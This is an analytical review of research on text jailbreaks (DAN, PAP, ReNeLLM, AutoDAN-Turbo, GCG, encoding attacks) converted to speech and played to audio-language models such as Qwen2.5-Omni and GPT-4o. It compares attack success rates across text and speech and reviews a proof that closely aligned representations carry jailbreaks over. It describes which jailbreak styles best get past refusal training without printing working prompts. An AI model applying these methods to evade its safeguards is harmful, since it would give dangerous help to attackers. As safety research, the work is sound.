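# Text jailbreaks read aloud to audio-language models: whether they keep, lose or gain force

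## What is compared when a text jailbreak is read aloud

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound as input, alone or with text, so users can speak to it instead of typing. Its developers usually start with a text model trained to refuse dangerous requests, then add audio input. Researchers have to test whether the model still refuses when the requests are spoken. A common test uses jailbreaks, which are written prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have a speech synthesiser read the jailbreak aloud and play the recording to the model. Ideally, they also give the same model the same prompt as text. In *JALMBench*, a large benchmark of such tests, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "text-transferred attack" for a jailbreak written for text and converted to speech, here with its words unchanged.

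### Refusals, and prompts that get around them

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it gets, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good replies, and on judgements of which of two replies is better. Some of those requests are harmful, and the good reply to them is a refusal. After enough of this refusal training, the model refuses most plain harmful requests (forbidden questions asked directly, with no jailbreak).

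Refusal training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics to check before answering. A request that looks unlike the training examples may therefore get through even though its meaning is the same. Jailbreaks exploit this weakness. Speech might also get past refusal training, even when no one intends it to, because the model's internal representation of a spoken request differs from that of a typed one. According to Peng and colleagues, audio-language models inherit only part of the underlying text model's safety, and how much they inherit depends on how the developers connected audio input to the text model.

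The studies convert a fairly small set of jailbreak families to speech:

- DAN, for "do anything now", is a collection of role-play prompts that users posted online, in which the model has to play a character without restrictions.
- DeepInception buries the request in a story within a story, several layers down.
- ICA, the in-context attack, puts a few harmful questions with compliant answers in front of the real request.
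- PAP, for persuasive adversarial prompts, rephrases the request with persuasion techniques that social scientists have catalogued.
- ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and nest it in an innocent-looking task, such as editing code.
- AutoDAN-Turbo sets an attacking model to invent strategies by itself and to keep a library of the ones that worked.

Some of these families are easier to read aloud than others. A PAP prompt is ordinary prose and sounds natural enough when spoken. A ReNeLLM prompt relies on layout. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Alignment Curse* how the synthesiser may skip brackets, quotation marks and line breaks, or pronounce them as words, which turns a precise editing task into a vague request to paraphrase something. The prompt then loses part of what made it work, even though its original wording is unchanged.

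### From the loudspeaker to the reply

A speech synthesiser might take two seconds to read "How do I pick a lock?" aloud. Before any model receives the audio, the synthesiser has given the sentence a voice, with an accent, a pace and perhaps a mood that the typed version lacked. The next step depends on how the system takes in sound.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech and a text model answers the transcript. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a third model to speak the reply. The text model receives the words as if the user had typed them, without tone or accent. But the recogniser can make mistakes. If it transcribes "lock" as "log", the text model gets a harmless question, and its reply doesn't show whether it would have refused the original.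 Chen and colleagues treat the cascaded system as the limiting case in which a text jailbreak is certain to carry over to speech. That seems right only insofar as the transcript reproduces the original prompt, and a recogniser cannot restore a line break that the synthesiser never voiced.

A continuous encoder does without the transcript. It turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers), and a further component projects them into the language model's input space, the same space in which the model represents pieces of text. Chen and colleagues set out the steps for Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba:

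1. The system computes a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.
2. An encoder and a projector condense the spectrogram into $m$ vectors of length $d$, which form a matrix $\mathbf{A} \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}$.
3. Any accompanying text becomes $n$ vectors of the same length, $\mathbf{T} \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}$.
4. The language model reads the two as a single sequence, $\mathbf{M} = (\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{A})$, and writes its reply from that.

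Qwen2-Audio, an earlier model in the same line, produces 25 audio vectors per second, so the lock question becomes about fifty vectors when spoken, compared with perhaps seven text tokens when typed. Peng and colleagues found that an ICA prompt with three examples averages 330 seconds of speech, which at this rate is more than 8,000 vectors. They report that such recordings are often longer than a model can take in at once, so a jailbreak can fail in speech without the model refusing it.

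The vectors carry more than the words, so tone, accent and background noise can all reach the language model. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that this keeps information a transcript discards, but also gives sound more ways to influence the meaning. Training creates a further risk. Developers typically train the encoder and projector first while holding the language model fixed, then train everything jointly. Both stages train the system to predict the right text, and nothing in that objective singles out refusals. The vectors for a spoken request could therefore be close enough to those for the written version for the model to understand the request, but not close enough to trigger a refusal.

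The remaining design uses discrete audio tokens. A tokeniser cuts the sound into short units and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed vocabulary, which the model then reads as it reads text tokens. GLM-4-Voice, an open model that works like this, uses one token for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so the lock question becomes 25 tokens. The model can't distinguish sounds that share an entry, so fine differences in timing and timbre are lost. The audio tokens are new to the original text model, which has to learn their meaning from training on mixed speech and text. Some evidence suggests that the choice between vectors and tokens affects how well refusals survive, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the training that goes with it.

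Many recent systems are omni-models, which are audio-language models trained jointly on text, audio and usually images. The term does not specify how the model takes in sound. Qwen2.5-Omni is an omni-model that uses a continuous encoder. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained end to end on text, vision and audio, is also an omni-model.

### Four measurements

To know what speech does to a jailbreak, one needs four numbers for the same model: how often it answers plain harmful requests in text, how often it answers them in speech, and the same pair for the requests with a jailbreak around them. Each number is usually an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests answered. In symbols, with $n$ requests,

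$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i,$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the reply to request $i$ counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. Somebody has to decide on $E_i$. In most of the newer work this is a judge model, a language model used to score the replies of the model under test. Peng and colleagues have GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 to 5 and count a 4 or a 5 as a success.

Chen and colleagues report two other measures. The non-refusal rate is the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", whether or not they contain anything harmful. The StrongREJECT score grades how specifically and convincingly a reply fulfils the request, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rambling, useless reply with no refusal phrase counts fully towards the first measure but hardly at all towards the second. This is one reason studies that use different measures may only seem to disagree.

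The modality gap is then success in speech minus success in text, for the same prompts and the same model, in percentage points:

$$G = S_{\text{speech}} - S_{\text{text}}.$$

Above zero, speech is less safe. Every model has one gap for plain requests and another for each jailbreak, and the two need not have the same sign. Here is an invented model for which they do not:

| Invented figures | Text | Speech | Modality gap |
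|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Same request inside a jailbreak | 60% | 40% | −20 |

Speech makes this model less safe against plain requests but safer against the jailbreak, so a researcher who tested only one of them would measure correctly but miss half of the effect.

The table also shows that "losing force" can mean two things. The jailbreak succeeds less often in speech than in text (40% against 60%), and it adds less to the plain request's success rate (10 points in speech against 50 in text). A jailbreak can lose force in one sense but not the other. If the spoken jailbreak had succeeded 65% of the time, its gap would have been +5 points, but it would still have added only 35 points in speech, because the plain request already succeeds more often in speech than in text.

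Something like the invented pattern does occur. On LLaMA-Omni, an open model with a continuous encoder, Peng and colleagues measured 9.6% success for plain requests in text and 58.9% in speech, a gap of +49.3 points. With a DAN prompt around the requests, success was 25.2% in text and 11.4% in speech, a gap of −13.8 points. In speech, the plain requests therefore succeeded about five times as often as those with the DAN prompt. The team sampled only one DAN template from the collection, so the result may not hold for role-play in general, but it does show that the two gaps can have opposite signs on a real system.

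Six of the twelve models that Peng and colleagues tested, including LLaMA-Omni, require an audio input, so the team paired the written prompts with one second of silence for these models. The silence may have affected the text results. *RedVox* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark for speech models, compared written requests with and without a non-speech recording (silence or noise). It found that open models gave more unsafe replies with the recording, by up to 20% for one, Voxtral. If LLaMA-Omni reacts in the same way, its text figures are somewhat too high, and correcting them would widen the plain-request gap and shrink the DAN gap towards zero.

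### When the text column is missing

Shen and colleagues played forbidden questions to GPT-4o through the ChatGPT app, with and without well-known online jailbreaks around them. The plain questions succeeded 23.3% of the time and the jailbroken ones 3.3%, so on this model, at that time, the jailbreaks made a spoken question less likely to succeed. These results don't show whether speech weakened the jailbreaks, because the main experiments include no text run on GPT-4o, and the evidence that these prompts work in text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If GPT-4o would have answered 60% of the jailbroken questions in writing, the gap between speech and text would be about −57 points. If it would have answered only 3% in writing, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it against prompts that were by then famous, there would be almost no gap.

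The same limit applies to newer and larger experiments. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, gave ten open models audio only. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time and a directly voiced jailbreak 17.6%, so the jailbreak added about ten points. How much it would have added in writing is unknown, so these results can't be used to calculate a modality gap. A language model also rewrote each request before synthesis, so this is not quite a text-transferred attack in the sense used here. Audio-only testing is common in this field. Aloufi and colleagues list eight earlier works on the safety of audio-language models and mark six of them as using audio input alone.

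Early text results for GPT-4o do exist, although for other prompts. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (June 2024) tested several jailbreaks on the model as both text and audio, so the difference between the two can be calculated from its figures.

Papers that test both text and audio sometimes report the difference as a relative change instead of in percentage points. Aloufi and colleagues use "cross-modal safety inconsistency", the relative loss of safety from text to audio, and report about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The two units can give very different figures. If attack success rises from 2% to 4%, it has doubled in relative terms, but the modality gap is 2 percentage points.

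This work has led to three views. The first, which builds on Shen and colleagues' results, is that reading a jailbreak aloud weakens it because prompts written for the page are long, awkward to speak and easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues argue that text jailbreaks keep much of their force when spoken whenever a model represents the written and spoken versions alike. Other papers, including *RedVox*, find that speech itself makes many models less safe, with or without a jailbreak.

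## The case that reading a jailbreak aloud weakens it

The view that speech weakens a jailbreak goes back to an experiment that Shen and colleagues ran in May 2024 with a laptop and the ChatGPT app on a phone. They took 30 questions that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, five each on illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violation. One of OpenAI's speech synthesisers read the questions aloud, and the laptop played the recordings to the phone from about ten centimetres away in a quiet room. Two of the researchers then read each reply and decided whether it answered the question. The team ran the roughly 1,000 voice conversations by hand over ten days because OpenAI offered voice only in the app.

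The 23.3% success rate for plain questions represents 7 answers to 30 questions. Two of the answers were about hate speech, two about physical harm, two about pornography and one about fraud. Two more synthetic voices, one female and one male, produced the same rate in every area. Some of the questions are mild (one asks how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images), so an answer was not always a serious lapse.

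The jailbreaks were five prompts from *Do Anything Now* (2023), an earlier study with the same first author. In writing, these five had succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Combining each jailbreak with each of the 30 questions gave 150 spoken prompts, of which the app answered 5, or 3.3%. If the jailbreaks had made no difference, it would have answered 35, based on the success rate for the questions asked without a jailbreak. The app was not hard to fool in general, since an attack that the same team wrote specifically for speech succeeded 77.8% of the time.

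Shen and colleagues offer several explanations. The text jailbreaks averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to read out, which is inconvenient for an attacker and leaves many pauses in the audio. The app sometimes mistook a pause for the end of the user's turn and replied early. In one case it started answering after the opening sentence, an invitation to play a game, and so missed the forbidden question.

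However, the model gave most of the jailbreaks a short refusal, even when the team replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as what 1 + 1 equals. A system that judged only the question would have answered the harmless one. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks by their wording or meaning, whatever question they contain. Refusal training on those same prompts could produce the same behaviour without a separate filter, and the replies aren't enough to tell the two apart.

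The explanations can't both apply to the same trial, because a safeguard can only recognise a prompt that arrives more or less intact, and an early reply means that part of it never arrived. The paper does not report how many failures each cause produced, but "most" prompts drew refusals, so recognition probably caused more of the failures. Recognition has little to do with speech, since a safeguard that catches a famous prompt played through a loudspeaker would presumably catch it typed as well.

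### The same kind of prompt in writing

There is still no text figure from GPT-4o to compare with the 3.3%. The 95% is a poor substitute because *Do Anything Now* had been public since August 2023, which gave OpenAI nine months to train against its prompts.

*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* comes close to filling the gap. The paper tested GPT-4o on text prompts made by inserting requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, into six typical jailbreak templates collected from the internet. The success rate was 0.0%, lower than for the same requests without a template. The strangest part of the voice result, that a jailbreak succeeded less often than a direct question, therefore also occurs in text.

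Subtracting one figure from the other puts the modality gap at roughly +3 points, though the two experiments used different templates and requests. Subtracting the 95% instead would give −92 points, but that comparison also changes the model. On this evidence, most of the apparent weakening came from the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o rather than from text to speech.

### What the ChatGPT app was running

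Another problem with the experiment is what the phone was connected to. Shen and colleagues describe their target as the end-to-end GPT-4o, which takes in sound directly. OpenAI announced that model on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), but released only text and image input and text output that day. A new voice mode was due to reach paying subscribers as an early test version "in the coming weeks".

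When a user selected GPT-4o, the ChatGPT app still used its older, cascaded voice mode. Two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, the software developer Simon Willison explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) that the app sent the user's speech to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. GPT-4o then answered the transcript as text, and a third model read the answer aloud. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app telling users that the new voice mode was not yet available.

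VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT voice mode* reported that OpenAI had delayed the new mode by at least a month and planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn. When the first users were about to get it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the release a limited "alpha" test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available*. Shen and colleagues used ordinary Plus accounts and published before the end of May, so they almost certainly tested a cascaded system.

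If GPT-4o read a transcript, the 3.3% is a text result, affected by any recogniser errors and any early replies. That would explain why it is so close to the 0.0% from the written templates, and why three different voices gave identical rates, since a transcript contains no voice. But the experiment would then not show whether refusal training still works when a model receives vectors or audio tokens instead of written words, because GPT-4o would have received neither.

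The accounts may instead have somehow had the new mode early. If so, GPT-4o would have recognised spoken versions of prompts that OpenAI had seen mainly as text, which would be modest evidence that text safety training carries over to speech. It would not show that speech had weakened the prompts, and a filter running on a background transcript could also have produced the refusals. Later tests of GPT-4o's actual audio input are better evidence about that model.

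The early replies are a real effect under either interpretation, but they occur only in voice products built a certain way. In *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain that earlier voice systems used a small model called a turn detector to decide when the user had finished. The language model started work only after that decision, and a detector that decided too soon cut the user off. GPT-Live, which Willison (2026) wrote about in July, has no turn detector in the audio path. Its voice model listens and speaks at the same time, so a pause doesn't necessarily end the prompt. Researchers who give a model a complete sound file also avoid the problem.

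*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* reports a milder form of it, from tests in June 2024 that played prompts aloud to the ChatGPT app. ChatGPT sometimes replied "Sure" and asked for details, as a person might. Each attack was a single turn, so nobody supplied the details, and the success rate was slightly lower in speech than in text. A willing reply like this lowers the attack success rate just as a refusal does.

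### Prompts that are too long to take in

A fair test needs models that definitely take in sound and the same prompts in text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as a preliminary experiment in *AudioJailbreak*. They tried 50 requests from AdvBench, both plainly and inside five kinds of attack, first as text and then as synthetic speech. Three of the attacks were DeepInception, DAN and ICA. The fourth, which they call Multilingual, translates the request into other languages, because developers rarely do safety training in the less common ones. The fifth, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses an automatic search to find a string of near-gibberish that makes a model comply, and appends it to the request.

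The team tested four models and used a classifier to judge the replies. Mini-Omni and Qwen2-Audio have continuous encoders, SpeechGPT uses discrete audio tokens, and FunAudioLLM is a cascaded system. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (%) in text, then in speech.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | DeepInception | DAN | ICA | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 2 → 18 | 16 → 19 | 12 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
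| Qwen2-Audio | 2 → 4 | 8 → 19 | 86 → 58 | 100 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| SpeechGPT | 40 → 16 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 70 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| FunAudioLLM | 10 → 24 | 49 → 15 | 96 → 92 | 98 → 98 | 68 → 96 | 100 → 82 |

The team tried each prompt ten times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. This raises the success rates in general, but it makes the zeros very reliable, since each one represents 500 failed attempts.

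On the three models that take in sound directly, the attacks averaged 42.7% in text and 9.1% in speech, a modality gap of about −34 points. Plain spoken requests to the same models averaged 12.7%, so asking directly again worked better on average than reading a jailbreak aloud. Without GCG the drop is larger, from 48% to about 5%, and nine of the twelve spoken results are zero. This is much better evidence for the position than the ChatGPT experiment, because it compares the same prompts on the same models in text and speech.

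Bad recordings can't be the reason. FunAudioLLM received prompts from the same synthesiser, and the four attacks other than GCG averaged 90.5% in text and 92% in speech on that model. Whatever stopped these attacks on the other three models happened after those models received the audio.

Chen, Song and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' length. Many continuous encoders have a fixed maximum audio length. For Whisper, whose encoder is also the front end of some audio-language models, it is 30 seconds. SpeechGPT has a limit of 512 tokens. The team measured how long the spoken prompts were and how many tokens the prompts took up as text and as audio. The second column of figures gives the share of an average recording that fits into 30 seconds, calculated by simple division.

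| Attack | Average length in speech | Share within 30 seconds | Text tokens | Audio tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41 s | 73% | 118 | 1,175 |
| DAN | 56 s | 54% | 194 | 1,688 |
| ICA | 57 s | 53% | 193 | 1,567 |
| Multilingual | 136 s | 22% | 497 | 4,082 |

All four fit within 512 tokens as text, but on average they exceed both limits when spoken. The same words take eight to ten times as many audio tokens as text tokens.

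The results mostly fit this explanation. DeepInception is the shortest of the four and was the only one to keep much of its force on Qwen2-Audio, at 58%. The GCG results are harder to reconcile with the idea that speech weakens jailbreaks in general. GCG strings depend on exact characters, so speech should weaken them most, yet on the three models that take in sound directly, GCG averaged 21% in text and 24% in speech. Some of that 24% comes from the plain request succeeding on its own, particularly on Mini-Omni, where plain speech alone reached 18%. But the spoken string still added 15 points on Qwen2-Audio and 19 on SpeechGPT. A GCG string is short, so the whole prompt has a good chance of fitting.

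FunAudioLLM showed the reverse pattern, handling the long prompts while GCG's success rate fell from 49% to 15%. When the team transcribed the spoken GCG strings with a version of Whisper, the word error rate was 49%, because many of the "words" don't exist and the recogniser replaced them. Punctuation, which a synthesiser doesn't pronounce, made up another 7% of the strings on average. So cascaded systems tend to lose the unusual characters, and the other designs the end of a long recording.

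Losing the end of the prompt matters a great deal for some attacks. An ICA prompt puts the real question last, so a cut removes the part the attacker wanted answered. Chen, Song and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio, given one such prompt, ignored the final question and answered the harmful question from the worked example instead. The attacker did not get the answer they wanted, but the developer can hardly count this as a success, because the model gave dangerous advice instead of refusing.

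A developer could remove this accidental protection by letting the model accept longer recordings, without changing its safety training. The same caution applies to Peng and colleagues' ICA recordings, which are even longer, and perhaps to their DAN result on LLaMA-Omni.

It is less clear how much of the −34 points comes from length alone. The durations and the ICA example are good evidence that length matters, but a model may also fail to follow a long recording that it does take in whole. A direct test would shorten one jailbreak in steps, keep its strategy the same, and give the model each version as both text and speech. If success in speech recovered once the prompt was short enough to take in whole, length would be the cause; otherwise, some other property of speech would have to be responsible.

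### What a jailbreak loses in speech

The strongest version of this position is that jailbreaks depend on their form as well as their meaning. A plain harmful request consists of little besides its meaning, so it survives being read aloud as long as the model can understand the words. A jailbreak may also need worked examples in a certain order, a long set of rules before the question, or characters that nobody can pronounce. Speech removes some of this, such as the layout of a ReNeLLM prompt, and input limits or turn detectors cut off the rest. That would explain why Mini-Omni became easier to attack with plain requests but harder to attack with jailbreaks when they were spoken.

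Speech should therefore weaken long or symbol-heavy jailbreaks most and those written in ordinary prose very little. The small June 2024 tests on the ChatGPT app fit this prediction. PAP, which relies on persuasion, succeeded with 35 of 40 requests in text and 32 of 40 in speech. BAP, in which a language model refines the wording of a request step by step, fell from 36 to 34. GCG worked once in 40 attempts in text and never in speech. The app was almost certainly still transcribing speech then, so the tests measured how well the jailbreaks survive transcription. They did not show whether a persuasive prompt would work as well on a model that processes the audio directly.

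## The case that text jailbreaks carry over to speech

A jailbreak written in ordinary prose that still works after transcription may also work on a model that processes the audio directly. Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Curse*. They applied three text jailbreaks (PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM) to each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They then gave the prompts, as text and as synthetic speech, to four open omni-models (Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes, its successor Qwen3-Omni, and InteractiveOmni) and to GPT-4o-audio, the version of GPT-4o that accepts audio through OpenAI's API.

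These are mean StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the speech score divided by the text score.

| Prompt | Text | Speech | Share kept in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.04 | 0.05 | – |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 | 85% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 | 70% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 | 63% |

All three jailbreaks scored 0.12 to 0.26 lower in speech than in text, so they carried over only in part, but these losses were modest compared with the scores that remained. A spoken PAP prompt scored fourteen times as high as a plain spoken request, whereas in the tests by Chen, Song and colleagues the spoken jailbreaks did worse on average than simply asking.

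Chen, Song and colleagues blamed the length of their recordings, but the newer prompts are not especially short. Chen and colleagues print a PAP prompt of about 115 words and an AutoDAN-Turbo prompt of about 200. In one set of prose jailbreaks that Feng and colleagues recorded, prompts averaging 58 words took 25 seconds to read. At that pace, the two examples would last roughly 50 and 85 seconds, well over the 30 seconds that some continuous encoders accept. Two examples don't establish an average, but they suggest that length defeats a jailbreak only when a model can't process the whole recording, and the newer models apparently can.

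The result also doesn't depend on one synthetic voice. Chen and colleagues repeated the PAP test with five voices, three speaking speeds and three synthesisers. On the three Qwen models, the spoken prompts always scored between 0.79 and 0.89. On InteractiveOmni, where the attack was weakest, they scored between 0.25 and 0.47, so the choice of recording mattered more there.

### Compared with attacks made for audio

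Researchers have also designed attacks specifically for sound. If these worked much better than text jailbreaks read aloud, the carry-over would matter less in practice. Chen and colleagues compared the two in the setting that seems to favour audio attacks most, where the attacker can only speak to the target, as with a voice assistant that has no keyboard.

They developed the text jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, kept those that scored at least 0.75 on it, and played them to other models. They ran the audio attacks directly on each target. Speech Editing changes how a plain request sounds, for example its accent or speed. VoiceJailbreak is the story-based attack by Shen and colleagues. Multi-AudioJail varies the language and accent and adds acoustic effects. The table gives StrongREJECT scores for the three open targets, and the mean also includes GPT-4o-audio.

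| Spoken attack | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | InteractiveOmni | Mean of four targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Multi-AudioJail | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Speech Editing | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| VoiceJailbreak | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the text-transferred attacks "consistently outperform" the audio attacks. That is true of the means, but not of every model. On InteractiveOmni, Multi-AudioJail beat all three text jailbreaks by a wide margin, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni it was slightly ahead of ReNeLLM.

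The selection step also probably removed the harder requests for the text jailbreaks but not for the audio attacks, since just over 70 prompts passed the 0.75 threshold on Qwen3-Omni. In the worst case for the text jailbreaks, where the missing 30 or so requests all scored zero, the means would fall to about 0.50 for PAP, 0.41 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.34 for ReNeLLM. PAP would still lead, but the other two would drop below Multi-AudioJail's 0.43. The audio attacks had an advantage too, because Speech Editing and Multi-AudioJail each used twenty variants of a request and needed only one to work.

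The evidence that PAP carries over to speech is solid, and the evidence for the other two is weaker. It is still surprising that prompts written as text and tuned on a different model compete with attacks designed for audio.

### Why similar representations should give similar replies

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the carry-over. Developers of omni-models want a spoken question to get the same answer as a typed one, so they train the audio components to produce internal representations close to those of the equivalent text. This closeness is called "modality alignment", which is unrelated to a model's values. Better modality alignment makes the model treat the spoken and typed versions of a prompt more alike, including when the typed version is a jailbreak that works, which explains the "curse" in the paper's title.

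The argument is a short proof about probability distributions. Each jailbreak prompt in a collection, when given to the model as text, produces an internal representation $z$, an intermediate vector in the model's computation. These vectors follow a distribution $P_{\text{text}}$. The spoken versions of the same prompts give a second distribution, $P_{\text{audio}}$, over the same space.

The proof uses two measures of how far apart the distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any one region $A$ of the space:

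$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{audio}}, P_{\text{text}}) = \sup_{A}\,\bigl|P_{\text{audio}}(A) - P_{\text{text}}(A)\bigr|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{audio}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{audio}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right].$$

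The KL divergence is also 0 for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit. It is infinite if speech produces representations in a region where text produces none.

As an invented example, suppose that representations fall into two regions, with 80% of written prompts and 70% of spoken prompts in the left one. The total variation distance is 0.10, and the KL divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.028$. If the model replies unsafely to every prompt in the left region and refuses every prompt in the right, the attack succeeds 80% of the time in text and 70% in speech, a difference equal to the total variation distance. No rule based only on the region could produce a larger difference.

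The general proof has three steps:

1. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe outputs and $f(z)$ the probability that the model produces one of them from representation $z$. The language model is the same whichever way the prompt came in, so $f$ is the same function for text and speech. The overall chance of an unsafe output is the average of $f$ over $P_{\text{text}}$ in one case and over $P_{\text{audio}}$ in the other.
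2. Because $f$ is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The averages of such a function over two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance. To see why, choose a threshold $t$ and look at the region where $f(z) > t$. The probabilities of that region differ by at most the total variation distance, and the average of $f$ is the average of those probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1.
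3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the KL divergence is at most $\delta$, then

$$\bigl|P_{\text{audio}}(Y \in U) - P_{\text{text}}(Y \in U)\bigr| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

In the invented case, the formula gives a limit of about 0.12, slightly more than the true 0.10. The limit applies in both directions, so speech could also be the less safe version. The same reasoning implies that defences that work in text should also carry over to speech.

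The right-hand side reaches 1 when $\delta$ is 2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the formula sets no useful limit from that point on, and Chen and colleagues call a KL divergence of 2 the "curse line". An attacker needs a lower divergence to be guaranteed some success in speech. For a jailbreak that succeeds 80% of the time in text, $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ must be below 0.8, which means a KL divergence below 1.28.

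For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the estimates and results are as follows.

| Jailbreak | Estimated KL | Largest difference allowed | Observed drop from text to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.26 |

The observed drops are in StrongREJECT scores, not probabilities, but step 2 works for any quantity between 0 and 1. The drops for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo are within their limits, and ReNeLLM has no limit to compare its drop with. It seems odd that ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo dropped by almost exactly the same amount, although the KL estimate for ReNeLLM is fifteen times as large.

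The paper also reports the share of its text score that each jailbreak kept in speech on this model: 100% for PAP, 90% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 58% for ReNeLLM. The two sets of figures presumably come from different runs, because AutoDAN-Turbo's drop of 0.25 can't be a tenth of a score that never exceeds 1. Both sets are compatible with the theorem, but only the second shows the contrast between AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM that the KL estimates are supposed to explain.

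### Where the carry-over breaks down

The largest losses occurred for one jailbreak, ReNeLLM, and on one model, InteractiveOmni. Chen and colleagues attribute both to failures of modality alignment, with different causes.

ReNeLLM's editing tasks depend on punctuation and layout, which the synthesiser drops or garbles. For instance, a code comment read aloud may sound like a remark addressed to the model, which then explains the code instead of completing it. In plots of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's final-layer representations, the spoken ReNeLLM prompts form a separate cluster from the written ones, while the spoken and written versions of PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo prompts overlap.

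Chen and colleagues saw the same effect more clearly in a further test on Qwen3-Omni, where they added two attacks that disguise the whole request in a character encoding. ASCII encoding replaces each character with a number, and Base64 turns the text into a string in which capital and lowercase letters mean different things.

| Jailbreak on Qwen3-Omni | Dependence on exact characters | Text | Speech |
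|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | Low | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ReNeLLM | Partial | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| ASCII encoding | Complete | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Base64 encoding | Complete | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Speech has no capital letters, so reading a Base64 string aloud corrupts it unless the synthesiser announces every capital. The ordering fits the idea that a jailbreak loses force to the extent that its meaning depends on how it is written. It also fits the losses that Chen, Song and colleagues saw when a cascaded system transcribed GCG strings. ReNeLLM itself kept 84% of its text score on Qwen3-Omni, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better audio understanding can make up for some of the missing layout.

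On InteractiveOmni, however, even the prose jailbreaks lost about half their force when spoken. In the test with prompts selected on Qwen3-Omni, PAP scored 0.82 in text and 0.40 in speech, and AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.74 and 0.39. The KL estimates for this model are 2.93 for PAP, 3.13 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 3.28 for ReNeLLM, all above the curse line. Chen and colleagues conclude that InteractiveOmni represents speech separately from text, whatever the prompt.

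InteractiveOmni hardly ever refused the spoken jailbreaks in this test, as its non-refusal rates show, but its replies contained less of what the attacker had asked for. That doesn't make it safer in any useful sense. A model that follows long spoken prompts poorly would behave like this, and would presumably become easier to attack as its developers improved its speech understanding. This is the practical warning in *The Alignment Curse*, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

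### How far to trust the KL estimates

The KL divergence cannot be computed directly, because the distributions are unknown and the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues estimate it with a classifier. They train a logistic regression to distinguish representations of spoken prompts from those of written ones. If the classifier gives a representation probability $s(z)$ of coming from speech, then $s(z)/(1-s(z))$ estimates the ratio of the speech density to the text density at that point. The KL estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio over spoken prompts that the classifier has not trained on. When the classifier does no better than guessing, $s$ is about one half and the estimate is about zero.

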